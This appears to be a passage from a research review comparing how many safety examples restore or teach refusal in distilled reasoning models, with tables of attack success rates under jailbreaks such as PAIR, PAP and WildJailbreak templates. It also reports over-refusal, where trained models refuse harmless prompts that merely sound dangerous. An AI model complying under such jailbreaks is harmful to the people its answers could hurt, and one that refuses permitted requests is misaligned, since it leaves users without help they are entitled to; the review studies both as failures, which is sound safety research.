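RECAP has the lowest ASR in Yong and Bach's comparison, at 0.3% on StrongREJECT and 11.3% on WildJailbreak. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained with RECAP on 5,000 prompts: 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 prompts for reducing over-refusal, and 3,000 mathematics problems. For about half of the safety prompts, they started the model's trace with flawed reasoning from another model, which leaned towards helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The model earned a high reward only if it corrected the mistake.

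The gap between 24.6% and 11.3% on WildJailbreak may not be due to the two methods alone, because the students are apparently different. RECAP's two figures match those Peng and colleagues report for DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B. That model started with an ASR of 42.2% on StrongREJECT and 75.6% on WildJailbreak, as judged by GPT-4o. The Llama student that Yong and Bach distilled themselves started higher, at 81.7% and 94.1%.

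The RECAP experiments offer a fairer comparison because Peng and colleagues trained DeepSeek's student in three ways on the same data. One of these, DAPO, is ordinary reinforcement learning without the flawed openings.

| Training on the same 5,000 prompts | StrongREJECT, ASR | WildJailbreak, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 75.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.5% | 28.4% |
| DAPO | 3.2% | 27.1% |
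| RECAP | 0.3% | 11.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning and DAPO reach almost the same ASR on WildJailbreak, despite a large difference on plain requests. RECAP then more than halves the remaining ASR without any new prompts, so the plateau isn't caused by limits in this student's capacity or knowledge of harm. It has more to do with ordinary safety training never making the student recover from a bad start.

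The supervised row is also a reason for caution about the 50-example result. DeepSeek's student had learned from about 800,000 examples, not all of them reasoning problems. After supervised training on a set with 1,000 harmful requests, 26.5% of its answers on StrongREJECT were still harmful. A small number of safety examples might work well for s1.1 partly because its distillation was so short. The safety data, the judge and the order of training also differ, so this is only a suspicion.

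### Weaknesses of the design

Yong and Bach report no repeated runs with different random seeds, and they apparently drew one sample of STAR-1 for each dose. Chance can't plausibly explain a fall of 75 points, and the Llama student provides a second case, but chance could easily explain the differences between the larger doses, or between 4.9% and 8.1%. A sample of 50 could also leave out most of a category by chance, and one draw per dose isn't enough to tell how often that would matter.

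A more serious worry is the token limit on reasoning. The student had only 500 tokens for reasoning in the safety tests, compared with up to 8,000 in the math and science tests. A typical STAR-1 trace fits within 500 tokens but a typical s1.1 trace doesn't, so the limit favors a student that has learned to reason about safety in the style of STAR-1. With more tokens, that student might reason its way to complying, and the ASR would be higher in normal use. Or the student trained without safety examples might reconsider and refuse, which would make the original loss of safety look smaller.

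Results from Peng and colleagues suggest that the 500-token limit matters less than one might fear. They made DeepSeek's distilled models continue from the first 200 words of another model's trace. When the safest model, with 32 billion parameters, continued from an opening by the least safe, its share of safe answers on StrongREJECT fell from 72.2% to 35.1%. When the least safe model continued from an opening by the safest, its share rose from 14.0% to 51.1%. The first 200 words, which fit within 500 tokens, apparently have a large effect on whether the answer is safe. This may also partly explain why so few examples are enough, since a student that learns to open its trace differently will tend to finish it differently. A test at full length is still needed.

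The largest gap is that Yong and Bach didn't measure over-refusal. They used 100 XSTest questions, but only to find directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to compliance and perceived harm. The omission matters because their training mix pairs harmful requests with refusals and academic problems with solutions, but apparently has no harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. A student model could fit this mix perfectly by refusing anything that mentions a weapon or a crime, and it would then score very well on StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak.

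*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the research institute Ai2, includes an extreme example of how misleading a safety score can be on its own. The 70-billion-parameter K2-V2 Instruct scored 99.6% on the harmful half of a WildJailbreak test, the best of the eight models and training stages compared, but 5.7% on the harmless half. There is no evidence that the 50-example student has a problem this severe, but its ASR alone isn't enough to rule out a milder version.

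The experiment also had no control run that added benign examples instead of safety examples. Extra training alone is unlikely to explain the result, because 50 examples add only 15 updates to 315. The style of the examples is harder to rule out. STAR-1 traces are much shorter than s1.1's, and 50 short traces about cooking or cover letters might also have taught the student to treat everyday requests differently from mathematics problems.

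### Other mixing experiments

Few other experiments compare reasoning distillation with and without a known amount of safety data. The most similar ones fine-tune chat models on mathematics problems without long reasoning traces. *GR-SAP* (2026), a paper on preserving safety during fine-tuning, varies the mixing ratio of safety data from 0 to 0.3. A ratio of 0.1 was enough to cut OLMo 2's harmful score on WildJailbreak from 2.94% to 1.67% after training on GSM8K, and from 3.02% to 1.38% after training on MATH.

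Larger ratios mostly made safety worse. As the ratio approached 0.3, Llama 3's harmful score on WildJailbreak rose from 0.86% to 8.07% after GSM8K and from 0.62% to 4.54% after MATH. The paper suggests that too much added data introduces noise, which makes the model less able to recognize what to refuse. The experiment shows that adding more safety examples can increase harmful scores again, but it is a poor guide to how many examples a student with an ASR of 80% needs, because these models had lost very little safety.

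*DataRx* (2026) reports a similar reversal in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models trained on GSM8K, and the result depended on the source of the safety examples. A small number of examples from the Aegis dataset lowered the ASR substantially, but adding more sometimes raised it again. The paper attributes this to narrow coverage, since the model may overfit to the few kinds of risk it has seen. Examples from BeaverTails made the models less safe as their share grew, which the paper attributes to noise in the data. Yong and Bach report no such reversal with up to 500 examples, perhaps because Wang and colleagues had filtered STAR-1 heavily.

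*SAVeR²* (2026) also tests mixing, but by removing the general reasoning data from a reward-based form of safety training for reasoning models. Without that data, the model's general abilities declined notably and its safety didn't improve. This counts against the broad trade-off claim, because the reasoning data was evidently not reducing safety.

It is less clear how far these results carry over to other student models. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several chat models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples with long traces. They looked for cases where safety fell while reasoning held steady or improved, and found them in the Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but not in either of two runs with the 14-billion-parameter version. Gemma 3 4B showed mixed changes in safety and did worse on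 AIME. Ministral 3 3B got much worse at reasoning but no more harmful on their main test.

Even in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Zhu and colleagues saw the share of harmful answers rise only from 13.3% to 25.3%. Yong and Bach measured a rise of more than 75 points in the same chat model after a tenth as many reasoning examples. The two studies used different requests and judges, and Zhu and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, which probably limits the damage. The loss evidently depends on the training recipe, and the number of safety examples needed to prevent it presumably does too. The figure of fifty examples comes from the s1 recipe, which Yong and Bach tried on two chat models of similar size.

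Zhu and colleagues also kept their students safe with no safety examples in the training set. They added a penalty to the training loss whenever the student's internal activity shifted along a direction that separates refusing from complying. To find that direction, they needed 520 harmful prompts, each with a stock refusal and a compliant reply, but the student never trained on them. With the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 11.3% of requests, slightly fewer than the original chat model. A student can therefore stay safe without refusals in its training set if something else preserves its behaviour. It is unclear whether this would work in a student that had really learned to reason. Even without the penalty, training raised the model's AIME 2024 score only from 10.4% to 10.8%, so there was hardly any gain in reasoning that might have conflicted with safety.

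### Developers' own reports

Developers of open reasoning models are in the best position to run this comparison at scale, but the published safety results from two large open projects don't isolate the effect of safety data. *OpenThoughts* (2025), which searched for good reasoning data and published its recipes, reports results only for training without safety data. Its OpenThinker3-7B became less safe than the Qwen2.5 model it came from. The report describes "a clear trade-off between reasoning capabilities and safety" across its models and leaves adding safety data to future work. The pattern could therefore reflect a real trade-off or just a lack of refusals in the training set. Adding fifty STAR-1 examples to the OpenThinker3 mix would test whether the small dose still works in a much more heavily trained student.

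*Olmo 3* reports safety scores for successive stages of its 32-billion-parameter Think model. On the harmful half of WildJailbreak, where higher is safer, the model scored 17.6% after supervised fine-tuning and 17.5% after a further stage that trains on preferences between answers. The final version 3.0 scored 25.6%, and version 3.1 scored 71.7%. The score on harmless requests fell from 99.7% in version 3.0 to 92.3% in version 3.1, so some of the added safety came with more refusals of harmless requests. The stages and versions differ in more than their safety data, so these scores can't show how much of the rise came from any particular set of safety examples.

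## Experiments that add safety examples after distillation

When 50 STAR-1 examples are mixed with 1,000 mathematics examples, most of every batch trains the student to solve whatever it receives, which counteracts the refusal training until the last update. In later repair, the student trains on refusals last and without the mathematics examples, so a small number of refusals should have more effect. However, the student has to regain a habit that it may never lose in joint mixing.

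A high safety rate is also harder to interpret when the student is trained only on harmful requests and refusals, because it can fit those examples perfectly by refusing everything.

### Ten examples

Xie and colleagues tested the smallest number of complete safety examples, fine-tuning s1.1-7B on ten from each of three datasets in separate runs. They compared the results with training on the full datasets of about 1,000 examples each. In DirectRefusal, every trace is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" STAR-1's traces contain reasoning about a safety policy. The traces in R1-ACT, which In and colleagues built, contain a judgment of whether the request is harmful before they go any further. R1-ACT's 959 examples include 100 harmless requests, but all ten requests in the small run were harmful.

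| Safety examples | JBB-Behaviors, safe | StrongREJECT, safe | WildJailbreak, safe | Average of the three | BeaverTails, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 38.0% | 48.8% | 38.3% | 55.1% |
| DirectRefusal, 10 | 96.0% | 87.9% | 85.6% | 89.3% | 5.7% |
| DirectRefusal, 1,000 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| STAR-1, 10 | 98.0% | 98.1% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 3.1% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 95.6% | 98.4% | 17.1% |
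| R1-ACT, 10 | 93.0% | 75.4% | 96.8% | 88.4% | 28.8% |
| R1-ACT, 959 | 97.0% | 98.1% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 40.0% |

The averages are those that Xie and colleagues report, although the three scores for ten DirectRefusal examples actually average 89.8%. The share of the full gain that ten examples achieve is

$$\frac{S_{10} - S_0}{S_{full} - S_0}$$

where *S* is the average safety rate. For DirectRefusal this is (89.3 − 38.3)/(99.5 − 38.3), or about 83%. It is also about 83% for R1-ACT, and 99.7% for STAR-1. On the dose curve *R(n)*, with the full-set result as the ceiling, *k* comes to about 6 examples for DirectRefusal and R1-ACT and about 2 for STAR-1. The STAR-1 figure is very loose, since it depends on a gap of 0.2 points that could easily be noise.

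Ten examples can still involve a fair amount of training. In their main experiments, Xie and colleagues make five passes through the data at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵, and they give no separate settings for the ten-example runs. If those runs used the same settings, the student saw each example five times, which takes 5 updates if all ten examples fit in one batch, or 50 if each batch holds one example. With DirectRefusal, the student would have seen the same refusing sentence 50 times. The ten-example result is therefore better evidence that the student needed little variety than that it needed little training.

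Ten examples leave gaps in coverage that the 50 in the joint mixing experiment probably didn't. If STAR-1's eight categories were equally large, a random ten would miss about two of them on average. The student still answered 98.0% of JBB-Behaviors prompts and 98.1% of StrongREJECT prompts safely, which is hard to reconcile with the patchy recovery that the forgetting explanation predicts.

It is less clear that the students recovered their old behaviour. The original chat model answered only 56.8% of WildJailbreak prompts safely, while the students repaired with ten examples answered 85.6% to 98.4% safely. A crude new rule about when to refuse could produce rates that high, and these students also refuse many harmless requests. Xie and colleagues describe what ten examples restore as "surface-level safety".

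The BeaverTails results are also consistent with the student learning a blunt rule from ten examples, which is to refuse almost anything. With STAR-1 and R1-ACT, students trained on the larger set gave more harmful answers than those trained on ten examples, by 14 and 11 points. A thousand varied examples may teach a student to discuss some requests, and the BeaverTails classifier may count part of that discussion as harmful. The full R1-ACT set also contains harmless requests with helpful answers, which would discourage blanket refusal.

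### Eight examples of an opening sentence

*SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trained DeepSeek's distilled students to begin their reasoning about a harmful request with "Let's think about safety first". The training loss covers only the eight tokens of that sentence. The harmful prompts have no refusals attached, so the student generates the rest of the trace and the answer without examples to imitate.

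The safety training for DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B used 40 harmful prompts and 40 mathematics problems with R1's solutions. One pass through these 80 examples, in batches of four, took 20 updates and less than two minutes. On 60 StrongREJECT requests, the harmfulness score that GPT-4o assigned fell from 37.3 to 0. The share of harmful answers on BeaverTails fell from 36.2% to 7.7%.

Jeung and colleagues then varied the proportion of safety prompts in the mix. A share of 10%, which they equate with eight examples, substantially reduced harmful answers on BeaverTails, and the rate stayed flat from there to 100%. They call this 10% of the safety data, but eight is 10% of the 80-example mix, so the number of safety examples probably ranged from 8 to 80. If so, the smallest effective set contained 64 tokens of safety text, less than a fifth of one average STAR-1 example. As in the joint mixing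 experiment, the lowest number they discuss already works, so the minimum could be smaller.

They also tried using no safety examples. They left the student's parameters unchanged and inserted the sentence at the start of the trace themselves.

| Harmfulness | No repair | Sentence inserted, no training | Trained to write the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B student, StrongREJECT | 49.2 | 14.8 | 10.4 |
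| Qwen-7B student, BeaverTails | 41.4% | 22.1% | 12.7% |
| Llama-8B student, StrongREJECT | 37.3 | 9.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama-8B student, BeaverTails | 36.2% | 20.7% | 7.7% |

Inserting the sentence gave between 54% and 89% of the improvement that training gave. The student must have kept whatever it used to produce those safer answers, as it did when In and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt. The training examples then mainly need to teach the student to start this way on its own, which is a small thing to learn. This is better evidence for suppression than the finding that a small number of safety examples is enough, because here the students had no chance to relearn refusal.

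Training did, however, lead the Llama student to repeat the sentence often later in its trace, although its examples had it only at the start. The student wrote the sentence an average of 1.71 times per StrongREJECT request and 0.22 times per mathematics problem. Under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewording the request in response to the student's replies, the average was more than eight times per request.

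### A thousand carefully chosen examples

Wang and colleagues used STAR-1 to repair five of DeepSeek's distilled students. In the last step of building it from about 41,000 requests, they had thinned out the 2,368 top-rated examples by source and kind of harm. For each example *x*, they calculated the share *p*ₛ of the remaining data that came from the same source and the share *p*꜀ that fell in the same category of harm. The score for discarding it was

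$$P_{discard}(x) = p_s(x)\,p_c(x)$$

if both shares were at or above their averages, and zero otherwise. They removed the example with the highest score, and repeated this until 1,000 remained. The procedure keeps rare sources and rare harms, so a small set can cover a lot of ground.

The table gives the average safety rate over StrongREJECT, JBB-Behaviors, WildJailbreak and WildChat, a set of real conversations.

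| Size and family | Ordinary chat model | DeepSeek's distilled student | Student after STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, Qwen | 81.6% | 35.8% | 90.3% |
| 7B, Qwen | 80.7% | 45.4% | 93.3% |
| 8B, Llama | 85.0% | 55.7% | 94.6% |
| 14B, Qwen | 86.5% | 64.5% | 95.6% |
| 32B, Qwen | 88.0% | 68.4% | 96.1% |

The average gain is 40 points. Larger students gain less because they start out safer, and all five finish within six points of one another. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek's Llama-8B still gave harmful answers to 26.5% of StrongREJECT requests after supervised training on a set with 1,000 harmful requests. After training on STAR-1, the same student answered every StrongREJECT request safely. The two groups used different judges, but the difference suggests that Peng and colleagues' result had more to do with their training examples than with the student.

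All five repaired students also score 8 to 13 points higher on safety than the ordinary chat models. Much of the gap comes from WildJailbreak, where the 7-billion-parameter student scored 87.6% and the chat model 57.2%. When Wang and colleagues trained the chat models on STAR-1, the 7-billion-parameter one averaged 93.8%, almost the same as the repaired student's 93.3%. The final safety level thus seems to depend more on STAR-1 than on whether the model was distilled. Training on this many examples teaches the student new behaviour, so its success is poor evidence about how much safety survived distillation.

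STAR-1 is also often cited, correctly, as showing that 1,000 examples are enough. It doesn't establish a minimum, because Wang and colleagues didn't test fewer STAR-1 examples. The ten-example result suggests that most of the 1,000 were unnecessary for plain refusals.

The number of examples was varied for SafeChain, the older dataset of R1's own safe responses, using the two smallest students. A random 1,000 SafeChain examples raised the average safety of the 7-billion-parameter student from 45.4% to 67.1%, and all 40,000 raised it to 70.6%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter student, the figures were 35.8%, 66.1% and 71.3%. In both cases, the first thousand examples gave about 85% of the gain. On StrongREJECT, the students were slightly less safe after the full set than after the sample. More data of the same kind brings a student closer to a ceiling, but the ceiling was low here, since the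 STAR-1 students finished about 20 points above the best SafeChain results.

### A hundred examples that were too few

Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, found a much higher threshold. They made 4,000 disguised requests by putting each of 200 harmful questions from an existing benchmark into 20 hand-written jailbreak templates, which are prompts that try to talk a model out of refusing. Stronger models wrote responses, and a classifier called ReasoningShield removed those with an unsafe reasoning trace or answer. The researchers randomly chose 1,000 of the remaining responses as their standard safety set, then added 100 harmless questions from XSTest with R1's answers.

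They tested the students on 50 harmful questions from AdvBench in three forms: the plain question, PAP, which rewrites the question to be more persuasive, and PAIR, with up to three attempts. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-7B began with an average attack success rate of 63.3%. Training on a thousand examples with firm refusals in their traces lowered it to 6.7%, although some other kinds of trace worked far less well.

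Zhang and colleagues compared 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 safety examples on the same student. With every kind of trace, 1,000 examples left a substantially lower ASR than 100, and they recommend using about 1,000. The test is too small to settle much more, because a single answer moves a condition's ASR by two points and an ASR of 12% has a margin of error of about nine points. A moderate difference between 500 and 1,000 examples could easily be chance, but the large gap between 100 and 1,000 is harder to attribute to chance because it recurs across kinds of trace.

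They also ran the attacks on published models that other researchers had made by training the same student on safety examples. These included STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1, which was trained on 15,000 safety examples.

| Safety data for DeepSeek's Qwen-7B student | Plain questions, ASR | PAP, ASR | PAIR, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 64% | 66% |
| STAR-1, 1,000 examples | 0% | 14% | 42% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 1,000 examples | 4% | 4% | 12% |
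| RealSafe-R1, 15,000 examples | 0% | 2% | 8% |

A student trained on STAR-1's 1,000 examples still gives harmful answers to 42% of the questions under PAIR, although those examples seem more than enough for plain questions. The other set of 1,000 examples worked much better, perhaps because it consists of disguised requests. RealSafe-R1's 15,000 examples beat that set by only one or two answers out of 50 in each condition.

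### Why the thresholds differ

| Study | Student | Safety examples tested | Finding | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | 10 and about 1,000 | 10 give at least 83% of the gain | 5×10⁻⁵ |
| Jeung and colleagues | DeepSeek's Llama-8B | Probably 8 to 80 | 8 give most of the gain | 1×10⁻⁵ |
| Wang and colleagues | Five DeepSeek students | 1,000 | 1,000 are enough for plain requests | 1×10⁻⁵ |
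| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek's Qwen-7B | 100 to 2,000 | 100 are too few, about 1,000 are enough | Apparently 5×10⁻⁶ |

The tests account for some of the difference. The eight-example result was measured on BeaverTails, whose requests carry no attack. With 40 safety prompts, the SAFEPATH version of Llama-8B scored 0 for harmfulness on StrongREJECT, but PAIR still succeeded on 26.3% of requests. By that measure, 40 might be too few. Xie and colleagues used no attack that adapts to the student, so nobody knows whether their ten-example students would withstand one. Their WildJailbreak scores are encouraging, but those requests are fixed in advance.

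Students also differ in how many safety examples they need. Eight prompts were enough for DeepSeek's Llama-8B on BeaverTails, even though it had far more distillation than s1.1-7B. DeepSeek's students learned from about 800,000 examples, while s1.1-7B had only 315 updates. DeepSeek's Qwen-7B seems to need more safety examples than its Llama-8B. Jeung and colleagues gave Qwen-7B 400 safety prompts, ten times as many as Llama-8B, and it still ended up less safe on both StrongREJECT and BeaverTails. Zhang and colleagues also found that 100 examples were too few for Qwen-7B. The amount of distillation can't explain why two students of the same teacher differ, so the models they came from or the training settings must matter too.

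The learning rate may matter more than either. Zhang and colleagues found that the same safety examples left a much higher ASR at a rate of 10⁻⁶ than at 5×10⁻⁶, so a set that seems too small may just have moved the parameters too little. With the usual training algorithms, the learning rate times the number of updates roughly indicates how far the parameters can move. This product is 20 × 10⁻⁵, or 2×10⁻⁴, for SAFEPATH's Llama student, and at least 2.5×10⁻⁴ for Xie and colleagues' ten examples if they made five passes. It looks much smaller for Zhang and colleagues' run with 100 examples. Assuming they kept the 100 harmless questions, their batches of 48 give about five updates per pass, or only 2.5×10⁻⁵ per pass at the 5×10⁻⁶ rate, and the student would need about eight passes to match SAFEPATH.

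In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, more examples probably also meant more updates, so the benefit of going from 100 to 1,000 examples could come from either. Training on the same 100 examples for as many updates as the larger set would separate the two effects, but they report no such run. In their tests, learning rates well above 5×10⁻⁶ made the student less safe again and damaged its reasoning.

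A result from Xie and colleagues shows that the number of examples can be a poor predictor of the effect. They trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal with QLoRA, a lower-memory method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. After 15 passes at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the average safety rate was unchanged at 38.3%, although ten of the same examples had raised it to 89.3% under full fine-tuning. The learning rate can't be the whole reason, because a rewritten version of the data raised safety to 98.7% with the same QLoRA settings. There may also be an error in the table, since the scores before and after the failed run are identical to the decimal on five of the eight tests.

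The quality of the examples matters too, as the SafeChain comparison suggests. Wang and colleagues also trained the two smallest students on 1,000 examples that had gone through the STAR-1 process but that GPT-4o had rated lower. Those students scored 9 and 14 points lower than the ones trained on the best 1,000. Increasing the number of SafeChain examples from 1,000 to 40,000 made a smaller difference.

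Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, select examples by how the student reacts to them. They use a classifier to estimate, from the student's internal activity at each token, how likely the student is to refuse. In many unsafe reasoning models, this estimate stays high for most of the trace and then drops just before the answer. They fine-tune on the examples with the largest drops, reasoning that these are the requests the student comes closest to refusing but then fails to refuse.

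In their abstract, Yin and colleagues claim that training on 1.7% of the data improves safety about as much as training on the full set. In their introduction, they give the figure as 1.3% and report an ASR below 5% on harmful requests. The claim fits other evidence that most safety examples in a large set are redundant, but it doesn't show that careful selection is necessary, since Xie and colleagues got most of their gain from ten examples without selecting them carefully. Estimating the threshold from a percentage also requires the size of the full set. At 1.7%, a set as large as SafeChain would yield 680 examples, and one as small as STAR-1 would yield 17.

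## Comparison with students that never had safety training

Eight safety prompts were enough for DeepSeek's Llama-8B student, while a hundred were too few for its Qwen-7B student. DeepSeek built both students from models with no refusal training, so the safety examples probably taught them to refuse for the first time. This changes what we can conclude from the later repair experiments about why safety is lost.

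### Where DeepSeek's students began

DeepSeek's report on R1, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists the starting model and initial learning rate for each of its six distilled students.

| Distilled student | Starting model | Type | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 1×10⁻⁴ |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | 8×10⁻⁵ |
| Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | Base | 7×10⁻⁵ |
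| Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Base | 6×10⁻⁵ |
| Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Base | 5×10⁻⁵ |
| Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Chat | 2×10⁻⁵ |

A base model has only learned to predict text, and the two mathematics models are base models with extra mathematical pretraining. NVIDIA lists the same starting point for the 7-billion-parameter student on its model page. Only Llama-70B started as an Instruct model, the kind of chat model that s1.1 also started from.

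Safety papers tend to compare each student with the Instruct model of the same size and family. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored 35 points below the Instruct model on safety. Both models were trained from the same base model, so the gap mostly reflects the student's lack of safety training rather than a loss of safety during distillation. The base model would be the right baseline, but it is awkward to test because it may continue a request instead of answering it.

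The same problem affects the comparison in which Huang and colleagues found that better reasoners were more harmful. LIMO-32B and s1.1-32B descend from the Qwen chat model, but DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student descends from the base model. Without that student, harmfulness still rises with reasoning ability across the chat model and its two descendants, but three models are very little evidence for a trade-off.

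DeepSeek's students may even have become safer during distillation. About 178,000 of their 805,000 training examples (22% of the examples, but only about 6% of the tokens) cover general tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation. DeepSeek took some of these from the training data of an earlier chat model. It lists no safety category, but the general examples could include refusals. The reasoning traces are a less likely source of any safety gain, because DeepSeek generated them with an intermediate version of R1, before the reinforcement learning that rewarded harmlessness.

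### Students that did lose safety

The s1.1-7B student is a clear case of safety loss because it started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already had safety training. DeepSeek's Llama-70B is another, although its measured drops were smaller. Zhou and colleagues found a 27-point drop on requests to misuse a code interpreter, for example, while s1.1-7B lost 57 points on StrongREJECT.

The 70-billion-parameter student had about a hundred times as many training updates as s1.1, which had 315. One pass through 804,745 examples in batches of 64 takes about 12,600 updates, and DeepSeek made two or three passes, for a total of between 25,000 and 38,000. If the number of updates mattered most, Llama-70B should have lost more safety than s1.1-7B, but on these figures it lost less.

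The comparison is rough because the tests differ and Llama-70B is ten times larger. Llama-70B also had the lowest learning rate of the six students, and its general examples may have preserved some of its behaviour as a chat model. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that longer distillation necessarily erases more.

The other five students had no earlier refusal training for distillation to erase or suppress. This weakens the evidence for suppression that the SAFEPATH experiment seemed to provide. Qwen-7B and Llama-8B became much safer when Jeung and colleagues inserted a sentence into their traces, but these students must have acquired the ability to respond more safely in pretraining or from the distillation set, so the result doesn't show that distillation had disabled it. The same is true of the students of similar size that In and colleagues made safer with an added instruction.

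It also suggests that Llama-8B may have stayed fairly unsafe after supervised training in Peng and colleagues' experiments because it had more to learn than s1.1-7B did. But STAR-1's success with the same student suggests that the training examples were the cause instead.

### Teaching refusal to base models

Before reasoning models appeared, several groups measured how much safety data it takes to teach a language model to refuse. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's original LLaMA (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Falcon 7B, each on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. In separate runs, they added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples.

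The harmful requests came from a collection Anthropic gathered by asking people to try to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded them as instructions and wrote safe replies, most of them refusals. Without the safety examples, 44 of the LLaMA model's first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe.

Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it substantially. Bianchi and colleagues measured this with a model that scores how harmful each answer is, and a content filter from OpenAI gave similar results. The models' scores on standard tests barely fell. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, LLaMA 7B scored 77.2% without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

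With 2,000 safety examples, the largest number tested, the model became too cautious and responded to more than half of 50 harmless prompts as if they were dangerous. The prompts came from an early version of XSTest and included questions such as where to shoot a photo. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few harmless requests that sound dangerous. The 2,000 examples made up 9.1% of the training set. Yong and Bach used the same share in one of their runs, with 100 STAR-1 examples, but did not test that model for over-refusal.

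In the LLaMA experiments, the model trained without safety examples usually gave safe answers when asked for its opinion, for example on whether migrants cause violence against women. But it complied when told to write a reason why they do. A model with no deliberate safety training can therefore disagree with a harmful claim and still write in support of it. If a reasoning student does the same, that does not show that distillation suppressed an earlier habit of refusing.

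Models trained on safety examples worded as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", complied more often with harmful instructions, such as "Write a guide to breaking into a house", than models trained on examples worded as instructions. Refusal spread only partly from one form of request to the other. If STAR-1's examples had taught s1.1 to refuse for the first time, s1.1 might show similar gaps, but STAR-1 draws on 18 sources and probably contains both forms.

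### Larger doses

Meta ran a much larger test for *Llama 2* (2023), its report on the next generation of those models. It kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of a pool of about 100,000 safety examples, so the smallest nonzero amount was about 1,000. Each run started from the pretrained model and made two passes through the data.

Safety improved as Meta added more safety data, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same. The most unsafe answers disappeared gradually. This seems to differ from Yong and Bach's result, where 50 examples gave nearly all the benefit, but Meta used deliberately adversarial test prompts and scored the answers with a reward model. Yong and Bach's student also did worse on disguised requests than on plain ones, so the rarest failures may take more data to remove whether or not the student had earlier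 safety training.

More safety data also made the Llama 2 models refuse more harmless requests. With the full amount of safety data, they wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but they refused much more often on 210 harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

Meta's developers also observed that models needed fewer safety examples when their pretraining data had been filtered less aggressively for toxic text. Presumably a model learns to refuse hateful requests more easily if it has already seen hateful text. The number of examples needed to teach refusal for the first time would then depend on pretraining, so the figures for the original LLaMA may not apply to other models. Newer base models have probably also seen many chatbot refusals in text from the web, which could lower the number further.

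*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) compared training sets with 0%, 15% and 100% safety data in six languages. The 15% set had 35,457 examples, of which about 5,457 concerned safety. Supervised training on it cut harmful answers by 56.6% relative to the starting model. The safety prompts were variations on 100 human-written ones per language, so they were less diverse than their number suggests.

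This is a less certain case of first learning, because the paper describes its starting model, an early version of Aya 23 8B, both as pretrained and as instruction-tuned. In a sample rated by both GPT-4 and human annotators, the share of answers judged harmful fell after supervised training from 30.8% to 11.2% according to GPT-4, and from 56.7% to 25.6% according to the annotators. By either count, the model still gave harmful answers more often after thousands of examples than Yong and Bach report after 50, though the prompts and judges are very different.

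Aakanksha and colleagues also tested whether refusal spreads between kinds of harm. They separated universal harms, which people recognise everywhere, from local harms, which depend on culture, such as insults aimed at a particular minority. Supervised training on only the universal harms cut harmful answers about local ones by 56.7%, and training on only the local harms cut harmful answers about universal ones by 69.5%. So if their model really had no earlier safety training, the spread of refusal to untrained kinds of harm doesn't prove that a student is recovering safety behaviour it learned before.

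### Comparing the doses

| Experiment | Student or starting model | Earlier safety training | Safety examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | None | 500 to 1,000 | Much less harmful |
| *Llama 2* | Pretrained Llama 2 | None | About 1,000 to 100,000 | Safer with each increase |
| Aakanksha and colleagues | Aya 23 8B, early version | Unclear | About 5,457 | 56.6% fewer harmful answers |
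| Jeung and colleagues | DeepSeek's Llama-8B | None before distillation | Probably 8 | Most of the gain on BeaverTails |
| Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek's Qwen-7B | None before distillation | 100 to 2,000 | 100 too few, about 1,000 enough |
| Yong and Bach | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | 50 | 4.9% ASR on StrongREJECT |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Yes | 10 | At least 83% of the gain |

The number of safety examples a student needs is a poor guide to whether it had safety training before distillation. LLaMA, which had none, needed 500 or more examples, while s1.1, which had some, needed only 10 to 50. This difference fits suppression, which predicts that relearning safety takes fewer examples than learning it for the first time. But two DeepSeek students that also had no earlier safety training needed far fewer examples than LLaMA. Llama-8B apparently needed only about eight, fewer than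 s1.1, and Qwen-7B needed more than 100.

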